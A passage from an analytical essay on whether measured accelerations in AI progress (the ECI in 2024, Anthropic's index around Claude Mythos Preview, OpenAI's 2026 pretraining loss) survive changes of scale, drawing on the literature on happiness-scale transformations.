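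An analyst calculating a lag should use the first date on which the later developer had a model at or above the chosen level. If that developer's releases scored 45 and 55, drawing a line between them to estimate when it reached 50 would give different dates on different scales. A lag also depends on whether rivals want to catch up, as the Great Eastern's lead did.

Comparing compute works the same way. Suppose an older training method scores 20, 30, 40 and 50 with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, and a new method scores 40 with one unit. The older method then needs 100 times as much compute to match it, on any scale. But if the new method scores 60, which the older one never reached, we have to extrapolate, and the result depends on the scale. If we plot the scores against the logarithm of compute and extend the older method's last step in a straight line, we get 10,000 units. If we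 plot the logarithms of the scores instead, we get about 6,600.

D always has this problem because it depends on when the old trend would have reached a score that no earlier model had reached. Estimating this requires extrapolation, and the result changes with the scale.

### Gains that are larger on every scale

Sometimes the order of the scores is enough to show which of two gains is larger. If developer A goes from 20 to 60 while developer B goes from 30 to 50, A's gain is larger on every scale that preserves that order, because A started lower and finished higher. If A instead goes from 20 to 40 while B goes from 50 to 60, A gains twice as many points, but a scale that stretches the upper range enough would make B's gain larger.

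One gain is larger than another on every scale only if its range of scores contains the other's. If neither range contains the other, each gain covers some scores that the other doesn't, and stretching the scale over those scores can make either gain larger. Successive steps in a frontier series share only one score, where one step ends and the next begins. The order of the scores alone therefore can't show that the latest step was bigger than the one before.

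Loftus gave a similar rule in 1978 for experiments with two factors. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other, as when people forget faster under one condition than another. Loftus showed that if we know only that a score rises with the quantity it measures, we can trust an interaction only if it is a crossover, meaning that the order of the conditions changes. In the first example, A overtakes B, so the interaction is a crossover.

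Psychologists call the other interactions "removable", because some monotone transformation makes them disappear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, although the gain in speed is the same. They also surveyed psychologists, textbooks and papers, and found that the field was still largely unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus wrote about it.

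We can conclude more if we know which way a scale bends. Loftus considered measures that flatten out as the underlying quantity rises. If two curves spread apart towards higher scores on such a measure, they must also spread apart in the underlying quantity. Similarly, if each extra point on a benchmark takes more capability than the last, D measured in points is a lower limit on D measured in capability, because converting points to capability enlarges later steps more than earlier ones.

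Knowing that the curve is S-shaped helps if all the relevant scores are on the same side of its midpoint, but not in general, because the curve bends one way below the midpoint and the other way above it.

### The slope ratio at a kink

Rescaling also can't hide a sudden change of pace, provided that we can measure progress immediately before and after it. Suppose an index follows a continuous curve that rises at a rate of s₁ just before a certain date and s₂ just after it. Let y* be the score on that date, and let f be a smooth rescaling with a positive slope f′(y*) at that score. By the chain rule, the two rates on the new scale are f′(y*)·s₁ and f′(y*)·s₂. Their ratio is

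(f′(y*)·s₂) / (f′(y*)·s₁) = s₂/s₁

The slope of f cancels because the curve has the same score just before the kink as just after it.

Averages over longer periods don't have this protection, because they cover different scores, where f can have different slopes. For example, let y = t from t = 1 to t = 3, and then let y rise at a rate of 2 until t = 5, when it reaches 7. The average rate doubles after the kink. In logarithms, however, the average rate before the kink is (ln 3 − ln 1)/2 = 0.549, and the average rate after it is (ln 7 − ln 3)/2 = 0.424. The ratio is 0.77, so progress seems to slow down. Averaging over shorter periods brings the ratio back towards 2:

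| Time on each side of the kink | Slope ratio in y | Slope ratio in ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.90 |
| At the kink itself | 2 | 2 |

With real data, shorter periods make the estimates noisier. If each score has a standard error of 0.2, a slope calculated from two scores w apart has a standard error of 0.28/w. That is 0.14 over a period of 2, 0.57 over 0.5 and 2.8 over 0.1, when the true slopes are only 1 and 2. More scores would help, but record-setting models come out months apart, so a short period may contain only one or two of them. Shortening the period therefore reduces the scale's distortion of the ratio but makes the ratio harder to estimate.

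The result also requires a curve without a gap. If the index jumps from 3 to 4 at the moment its rate doubles, the ratio of slopes on a log scale is (2/4)/(1/3) = 1.5 rather than 2, because f has a different slope at 3 than at 4.

Finally, the rescaling must not have a corner of its own at y*. A scale on which every point above 3 counts as half a point would turn the example into a straight line. We can't rule out such a corner from a single series, but a second developer's series may help.

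### Comparing two developers

Suppose an index is a function g of true capability x. By the chain rule, a developer's rate of progress on the index is g′(x) times its true rate of progress. The factor g′(x) is the same for every developer at a given score, whenever it gets there. If the scale is stretched above some score, each developer should seem to speed up when it reaches that score. If a field-wide change speeds up every developer, they should all speed up on the same date, whatever their scores.

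In this table, developer B starts a year behind developer A, and both at first gain ten points a year. A's scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case is true.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, in both cases | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Developer B, if the scale is stretched above 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Developer B, if the field speeds up in year 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

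If the scale is stretched, B's scores start rising faster in year 3, at the same score where A's did. If the whole field speeds up, B's scores start rising faster in year 2, at a score of 40. In that case, the slope ratio at the kink should also be the same for both developers, even on the wrong scale, because the proof above holds at any score.

The lag between the two developers provides another check, and it doesn't require measuring slopes. No monotone transformation of the scale can turn a constant lag into a shrinking one. On the stretched scale, B reaches both 50 and 70 a year after A. If the field's pace doubles, B reaches 50 and every higher score only half a year after A, because it covers the same distance in half the time.

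Both checks require the gap in time between the developers to be larger than the uncertainty about when each trend bent. If B is only a month behind A, B reaches the stretched part of the scale at almost the same time, and the two explanations predict nearly the same data.

A speed-up at the same score is weaker evidence than it seems, since B would show the same pattern if it copied a new method from A a year later. A speed-up on the same date is harder to attribute to the scale, but the scale could still be the cause. In the last row of the table, it could be stretched above 50 if B made a year and a half's worth of progress in year 3 and then returned to its normal pace. B would then have gained half a year on A just as A reached the stretched part of the scale. This coincidence becomes less likely with each additional developer that speeds up on the same date at a different score, provided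 they all take the same version of the tests throughout.

### A sensitivity check

Often there is no suitable second developer, or the question is about the size of one particular jump. An analyst can then measure how much the answer depends on the scale:

1. Before the new score comes in, choose the main scale, the start of the earlier trend, and the size of D that would count as a jump.
2. Calculate D on that scale and on a family of others that bend by different amounts.
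3. Report where in the family the verdict changes.
4. Ask whether that much bending is plausible.

A convenient family is the Box–Cox transformations, named after the statisticians George Box and David Cox. They replace y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln y if λ = 0. These are the powers on Tukey's ladder after a linear rescaling, which doesn't affect D. For the invented yearly scores of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 60%, the last record has

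D = 3·(60^λ − 8^λ)/(8^λ − 1) − 1

when λ isn't zero.

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (years) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.4 | 21.3 |

D crosses AI Impacts' ten-year line at a λ of about 0.65, between the square-root scale and the raw one.

It is hard to say whether an exponent of 0.65 is plausible, but we can state the same condition in terms of how much a percentage point is worth. On the raw scale, the last step equals 22.3 years of progress. D subtracts the year the step took, so the step has to equal at least 11 years for D to reach ten. Since 22.3/11 is about 2, D falls below ten years if a point between 1% and 8% is worth, on average, more than about twice as much as a point between 8% and 60%. This holds for every monotone transformation, including those outside the Box–Cox family.

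That isn't much bending of the scale. A point in the lower range is worth 4.1 times as much as one in the upper range on the probit scale, 5.6 times as much on the log-odds scale, and 7.7 times as much on the logarithmic scale. The claim that the last record came ten years early therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale. The claim that it came early at all depends on it much less, since D falls below zero only if a point in the lower range is worth more than 22 in the upper range.

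Fixing the main scale in advance keeps the test from being circular. If scores have both a floor and a ceiling, the family of transformations considered should also include S-shaped ones such as log-odds, because each Box–Cox transformation bends in only one direction.

### How much bending is plausible?

Economists who study happiness have argued about this problem for years. Surveys ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", or how satisfied they are on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers usually treat the answers as evenly spaced numbers and compare averages.

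*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that happiness survey data almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. One reason is that people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research by transforming the scale in ways they considered plausible.

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018) assumes in its empirical appendix that happiness follows a bell curve within each group on some scale. If h is happiness on that scale, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, rescaling h to e^(ch) gives an average of exp(cμ + c²σ²/2). A larger c stretches the top of the scale, which favours the group with more variation. Suppose one group has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The first group has the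 higher average on the original scale, but the second overtakes it on the new scale once c is above 0.91.

The choice of scale can have large effects. Assuming a bell curve, Bond and Lang found that a percentage point of unemployment lowers average happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation. When they stretched the scale modestly (c = 0.375), a point of either was equally harmful. Nigeria ranked as the happiest country when they stretched the top of the scale enough to make happiness about as unevenly distributed as American wealth, and as the least happy when they stretched the bottom by the same amount.

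Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that reversals usually require some steps between answers to stand for much larger differences in happiness than others, and that evidence from economics and psychology suggests people don't use the answers this way. They also found a simple test of whether renumbering the answers could reverse a result. One group's average is higher than another's under every numbering that keeps the answers in order if, for every cut-off, a larger share of the first group is above it.

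The test also works for AI models. If one company's three models score 20, 50 and 90 and another's score 30, 60 and 95, the second company has the higher average on every scale. If the second company's models instead score 30, 60 and 70, the plain averages are equal, and either company can have the higher average on a different scale.

Both pairs of economists examined whether Americans became happier as national income rose between 1973 and 2006. The shares of people who answered "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell. When the three answers were spaced evenly, average happiness fell slightly. Kaiser and Vendrik calculated that it would have risen if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy". They granted that such a ratio might be plausible, but no numbering of the three answers made the rise statistically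 significant.

Bond and Lang did get a significant rise when they also allowed happiness to vary among people who gave the same answer. This required a c of −2.25, where the minus sign means the bottom of the scale is stretched. They compared the resulting skew with the skew of American incomes, which corresponds to a c of about 2.10. Kaiser and Vendrik described the same transformation as a ratio of gaps, with each gap about 9.5 times as wide as the next one up. The transformation seems fairly ordinary when described as a skew but extreme as a ratio of gaps, so an analyst who calls a rescaling plausible should say what it does to particular gaps.

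Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to settle this by measuring how people use the scales. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to move sliders to show how far apart they considered the numbers. For each person, they divided the standard deviation of the gaps by the largest value it could have. The result, C, is 0 if the numbers are evenly spaced and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, and few people were above 0.5.

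In another check, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height. The differences in average height between neighbouring ratings gave a C of about 0.14.

They then re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers, which included 28,522 estimated effects. Some monotone transformation could reverse the sign of about 60% of the effects, but a transformation with a plausible C could reverse only about 25%. Plausible transformations reversed almost none of the statistically significant effects that the papers' conclusions rested on. This supports Kaiser and Vendrik on the sign of an effect, at least for well-measured effects.

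The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. In data on 1.2 million Americans, treating the answers as evenly spaced gave an estimate that it would take an extra $226,000 a year to offset the harm of unemployment. Allowing a C of up to 0.2 turned that estimate into a range of $186,000 to $312,000.

D is a ratio of gaps, so its size is more like the unstable dollar figures than the stable signs. An 11-point scale has ten gaps, which average 10% of its length. If five of them are 4% and the other five are 16%, C is exactly 0.2. If the narrow gaps are all at the bottom, a step at the top is worth four times as much, relative to one at the bottom, as it would be if all the gaps were equal. If the wide gaps are at the bottom, it is worth a quarter as much. This much bending is normal for survey answers, and it could make a step that looks like four years of progress worth anywhere from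 one year to 16.

AI researchers can't simply adopt 0.2 as their own limit. The figure comes from how people read a survey question, which is unrelated to how benchmark scores depend on capability. C also depends on how finely we divide the scale. For the same smooth curve, C is about 0.3 times as large with 100 gaps as with ten. The defence of happiness research relies on direct evidence about spacing, and we have no comparable evidence for general capability. Bond and Lang's scepticism is therefore harder to answer for AI indices than for happiness surveys.

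### Floors, ceilings and error bars

Scores of 0% and 100% create a further problem because models with different capabilities can share them. Loftus's rules assume that no true success rate is exactly 0 or 1. Two models that both score 100% remain tied under every rescaling, but one may still be more capable. Similarly, models may have been improving even while their scores stayed at 0%.

Scores also bunch together before they reach the limit. If two models' scores are both approaching 100%, the gap between them must eventually shrink, whatever is happening to the models' capabilities. Wagenmakers and colleagues make this point about forgetting, since everyone's recall eventually approaches zero. In their view, floors and ceilings are only the most visible sign of a nonlinear scale, which can lead to the same false conclusions in the middle of the range.

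On the log-odds scale, a perfect score is infinite. Analysts often avoid this by adding a small number to the counts of right and wrong answers, but that number can then determine D. Suppose the yearly records on a test with 100 questions are 90, 94, 98 and 100. Adding 0.5 to each count gives the last record a D of 1.1 years, and adding 0.05 gives it 3.5. Adding ever smaller numbers raises D without limit. The perfect score may also not reflect any progress, since a model with a true success rate of 97% has about a 5% chance of getting one. A longer or harder test would help here, but a different transformation would not.

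Noise can cast doubt even on claims that hold under every rescaling. As Loftus noted, the measured averages can cross when the true ones don't. In the earlier example, A went from 20 to 60 while B went from 30 to 50. If those are percentages on separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between the developers is about 6 points at the start and 7 at the end. B's initial lead and A's final lead are both only 10 points, so we can't be confident that A overtook B.

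The sensitivity check should therefore vary the scores as well as the scale. If the 8% in the invented series comes from 100 questions, its 95% interval runs from about 4.1% to 15%. The table shows how the last record changes when each end of that interval replaces the 8% and the other scores stay fixed.

| Fourth score | D on the raw scale | D on the log scale | λ at which D is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
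| 4.1% | 53 years | 4.7 years | 0.31 |
| 8% | 21.3 years | 1.9 years | 0.65 |
| 15% | 8.6 years | 0.5 years | 1.08 |

If the fourth score is 15%, the last record isn't a ten-year discontinuity even on the raw scale. If the fourth score is 4.1%, the last record is a ten-year discontinuity on both the raw and square-root scales, because the square-root scale's exponent of 0.5 is above the crossing point of 0.31.

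## Did AI progress speed up in 2024 and 2026, or did the scale stretch?

Much of the recent argument about whether AI progress is speeding up concerns three bends in trend lines. The ECI bent upwards in 2024. Anthropic's version of the index did the same around the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which had barely moved for years, began to fall quickly in February 2026.

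### The ECI in 2024

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's rate of improvement almost doubled in about April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 points a year on the published ECI scale. Epoch AI later reported a similar acceleration of 90% in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

April 2024 is an odd date for a speed-up, because the first reasoning models didn't come out until that September. The method of fitting may explain it. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are almost five points apart in September 2024, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. If we extend the steeper line backwards, the gap shrinks by 8 points a year, so the lines meet about seven months earlier, in February. A fit whose two lines have to meet can therefore show a jump in September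 as a change in slope in the spring.

Ho and colleagues also tested their detection method on synthetic data, where its false positive rate averaged 38%. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only 2.6 (1/0.38). Someone who thought a speed-up was 50% likely should then think it about 72% likely.

Gregory Lewis's rival explanation is that newer benchmarks discriminate more sharply between models. Suppose a new benchmark has a true slope of 2, but the fit gives it a slope of 1. A model whose score on it improves from 12% to 88% gains four units of log-odds. Its capability has risen by two units, but the index shows a rise of four. Lewis adds that time horizons may share the problem, in which case the bend in horizons doesn't independently confirm the one in the ECI.

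The ECI can correct for a sharper benchmark if enough models also have scores on older tests, so this explanation holds only if the fit goes wrong in a particular way. Lewis suggested the artefact only as a possibility and expected most of the speed-up to still appear on older benchmarks.

### How much stretching would it take?

If the average pace was the same before and after April 2024, a unit gained afterwards must represent 51% (0.352/0.689) as much progress as a unit gained before.

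Suppose the value of a unit shrinks by a constant percentage as scores rise. To explain the bend, a unit at the top of the scale would then have to be worth about a quarter of one at the bottom. The midpoints of two adjoining stretches of a scale are always half the total range apart, so a unit's value must fall to about 51% over half the range, and to about 0.51², or 26%, over the whole range. An exact calculation with two years of data on each side of the bend gives 25%, and every other choice of dates gives 22–30%.

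That is a lot of stretching, but an unusual link function could produce it. If the link function is the mirror image of the log-log curve, each gap in the earlier four-model example shrinks to about two-thirds of the one before, so three or four such gaps in a row would be enough to produce this much stretching.

Even this much stretching doesn't remove the kink, because a smooth rescaling can't change the ratio of the slopes just before and just after it. Measured in units from the bottom of the scale, the yearly rate of progress falls from 0.35 to 0.22 over the first two years, jumps to 0.43 in April 2024, and then falls to 0.17. That would be a strange path for progress to follow, but with so few records it would be hard to distinguish from a straight line.

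### Two companies on the same scale

Comparing developers gives better evidence. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year but show one in late 2025, also of about twofold.

The capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for individual models agree with the first part of this:

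| Company | Models | Capability | Units per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 1.60 to 1.77 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 1.77 to 2.65 | 0.71 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.40 to 1.81 | 0.43 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 1.81 to 2.26 | 0.49 |

OpenAI's models improved almost five times as fast once they scored above about 1.8. Anthropic's models covered much of the same range, but their pace rose by only 13%. If a stretched scale caused OpenAI's speedup, Anthropic's true progress must have slowed by a factor of about four just as its models reached the stretched part, which seems unlikely.

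The factor of five is unreliable because it depends on a small gain between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4's score is uncertain. The comparison also treats capability as a single quantity. OpenAI's reasoning models may have improved most at the kinds of problem that the benchmarks favour. That gain would be real, but it would overstate how much the models improved at other problems.

### Eight curves on four metrics

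Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the speed-up depends on the metric or the fitted curve. It fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics problems, and an index based on WeirdML V2.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so the current rate of progress remains uncertain.

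More frequent releases don't explain the result. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for every day between records, to prevent release frequency from affecting the measured rate of progress, and reached the same broad conclusions.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a bend in the trend.

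The agreement among the other three metrics is weak evidence that their intervals are right, because the ECI and the mathematics index both assume logistic curves, and log horizons nearly match the scores from a Rasch-type model. If Epoch AI had used horizons in minutes instead of their logarithms, even a steady doubling would have curved upwards. The mathematics index avoids one of the ECI's weaknesses by fitting a curve to each question rather than to a benchmark's average score.

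WeirdML is more informative about the scale. Its index also uses a logistic curve but shows no apparent speed-up, so using that curve doesn't always create one. If the ECI's model were exactly right, the trend on every benchmark would steepen by the same ratio in log-odds. If WeirdML's trend really didn't steepen, progress sped up on some kinds of work and not on others.

Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating metrics are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It also warns against attributing too much of the acceleration to "reasoning". Within the same few months, companies began using more computing power to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning, and released models that write out their reasoning. The trend lines can't show how much each change contributed to the acceleration.

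### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, this version combines Anthropic's internal benchmarks with public ones and can score a model that has taken only some of them. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where Anthropic put the breakpoint. Anthropic did not attribute the speed-up to AI.

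A stretched scale could perhaps explain the lower figure. A unit at the top of the scale would have to be worth about 30% of a unit at the bottom. To explain the higher figure, it would have to be worth less than 10%.

But the range is so wide that a different worry comes first. Suppose an index has been rising steadily and a new model arrives E months ahead of the trend. If an analyst puts the breakpoint w months before that model, the later slope is

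(w + E)/w = 1 + E/w

times the earlier one. A model six months ahead of the trend gives a ratio of 1.86 with a breakpoint seven months earlier, and one of 4.3 with a breakpoint 1.8 months earlier. A single unusually good model could therefore produce Anthropic's whole range of ratios without any lasting change of pace. So could a lasting change that began shortly before the model came out.

If there was a one-off jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher level, but if the slope changed, they should keep pulling away from the old line. METR has since published a chart of Anthropic's index that includes unreleased models and shows a recent trend of 29 points a year, and argued that the change was not just a jump. A reader who redrew the chart in several ways found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well (dprkay,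 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

That estimate is based on a handful of data points, some of which may not be independent. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay believes each pair to be two versions of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year.

Some people attribute Anthropic's bend to coding agents that help its researchers. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's bend, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, so the industry's frontier did not speed up twice, to four times its original pace.

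Reinforcement learning could make the trend steeper but still straight, whereas help from AI should keep bending it upward, because that help should grow as the agents improve. Anthropic's public scores have looked roughly straight since the break, which slightly favours reinforcement learning, but the data are sparse. A stretched scale fits worst, because the two companies' trends bent at different scores.

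### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI developers should compare their models by log-perplexity and gave OpenAI's own figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

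*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

To see how rescaling affects this, suppose the two lines meet at a loss of 0.88, which roughly fits the published values. Suppose also that the first line covers the 39 months before the bend and the second covers the nine months after it.

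| Scale | Later average slope divided by earlier |
|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 7.1 |
| Perplexity | 6.5 |
| Typical probability of the right token | 7.8 |
| Loss above an assumed floor of 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Logarithm of loss above that floor | 10.3 |
| Logarithm of equivalent compute | 10.3 |
| Equivalent compute | 89 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. It falls from 2.59 to 2.41 in the first period and to 2.14 in the second, so the ratio drops slightly.

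The floor is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some text is unpredictable. Subtracting the floor doesn't change the ratio, because it lowers every value equally. Taking the logarithm afterwards does change the ratio, and the result depends on the floor. With a floor of 0.7, the ratio is 13.6.

Equivalent compute is the amount of computing power that would have lowered the loss as much if nothing else about training had changed. Scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training grows, often take the form

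L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, E is the floor, C is compute, and A and α are constants. Solving for the logarithm of compute gives

ln C = −(1/α)·ln(L − E) + constant

This row is a linear rescaling of the row above it, so the ratio is 10.3 for any α. The last row, which gives compute, depends on α. With α = 0.2, equivalent compute triples in the first 39 months and then grows fifteenfold in the next nine months.

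The choice of scale is a poor explanation for the break in loss. None of these scales removes the break, and the more natural ones for a scaling law make it larger. If the value of a unit of loss shrank at a constant percentage rate, a unit at the end would have to be worth about a seventieth of one at the start to equalize the average slopes. For the bend in the ECI, a unit at the end had to be worth only a quarter of one at the start.

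The fit and the data are less certain. Techkoll (2026), in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, reports that METR puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

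Suppose the new tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token. A model that predicts the code equally well would then have a 5% higher loss per token, which would partly hide real progress between the old models and the new ones. Correcting for this by raising the starting point of the earlier line by 5% increases its slope to 0.037 a year and lowers the ratio to 4.3. Multiplying every model's loss by 1.05 would have no effect, but this correction applies only to the oldest models, so it changes the measure and not just the scale.

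Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

The trend also depends on which models are included. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a similar loss to GPT-5.5, which came out after the bend. METR's lines describe OpenAI's models in general. A frontier series would include only models that set a new record for lowest loss, so it would probably show an earlier fall at GPT-4.5, no change for about a year, and then the rapid fall of 2026.

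### Why the capability indices did not bend too

A sevenfold change in the pace of pretraining might be expected to show up in other measures. But according to Techkoll, METR found no break at that time in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November report.

No change of scale can reconcile loss with these indices. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Models with equal losses stay equal however loss is rescaled, so the 22-point difference must come from something that loss doesn't measure.

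Most of the speedup probably came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also says that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss.

This also explains why the two measures give different results for 2024. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The ECI's speed-up happened during that period, so someone who tracked only loss would have missed it. The break in 2026 would not have been visible from the ECI alone.

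Open-weight models let researchers estimate how much of the ECI's rise happens without any improvement in loss. In late November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result changed little whether Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web pages or other pretraining text. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

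On 5 December, METR published a possible explanation for the missing break. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so they capture both this kind of progress and progress from lower loss. The balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. METR calls this a hypothesis and published it in a research note, which had less review than its reports.

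The index could have stayed straight only if progress from other sources slowed as progress from pretraining sped up. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year throughout and each fall of 0.01 in loss adds half a point. Pretraining would then have added 1.1 points a year before February 2026 and 7.8 after it, so all other sources would have had to slow from 12.9 points a year to 6.2. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but otherwise it would be quite a coincidence.

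It may also be too early to see a break. If the other sources had kept adding 12.9 points a year, the index would have risen by 20.7 points a year after February, which is only five extra points in nine months. Epoch AI's interval for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is wider than that, running from 151.5 to 158.4. The lack of a visible break in the indices is therefore fairly weak evidence that capability didn't speed up.

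### Did delayed gains arrive together?

Even a real break in the loss trend may not mean that research is moving faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated gains at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as the combined result of two years of research. The model dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when the trend bends. OpenAI could also catch up quickly on computing power because it had more than its earlier pretraining runs had used. gw considers delayed gains the null hypothesis and criticizes METR's report for omitting it.

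The formula for D gives a sensible result in such a case if the earlier trend starts before the delay. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and loss fell by 0.08 between them. At that rate, loss would have reached 0.76 in early 2025, so the model that reached it in 2026 was more than a year late. If the earlier trend starts at GPT-4 instead, it is almost flat, so the same model looks many years early.

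Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and scaling laws predict that loss falls more slowly as it approaches its floor. Still, the comparison shows how much of the sevenfold ratio comes from slow progress in the years before 2026.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, supports this reading. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies measured loss on different data, so the levels aren't directly comparable. But if both had sped up because AI was now doing much of the research, we would expect Anthropic's speed-up to be more obvious than it is.

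Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether the speedup came from delayed gains or faster research. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If log-perplexity keeps falling by 0.156 a year, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months. If OpenAI has used up its backlog of delayed gains and returns to 0.022 a year, it takes 2.7 years. The choice of scale changes the forecast much less. If the logarithm of loss above a floor of 0.6 keeps falling at its 2026 rate, the same improvement takes about eight months instead of under five.

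Pachocki also wants to use loss to slow AI development. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The choice of measure affects such a limit, but the choice of scale does not, because a log-perplexity of 0.70 and a perplexity of 2.01 are the same threshold. Ivanov calculates that, if the open-weight results carry over, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.
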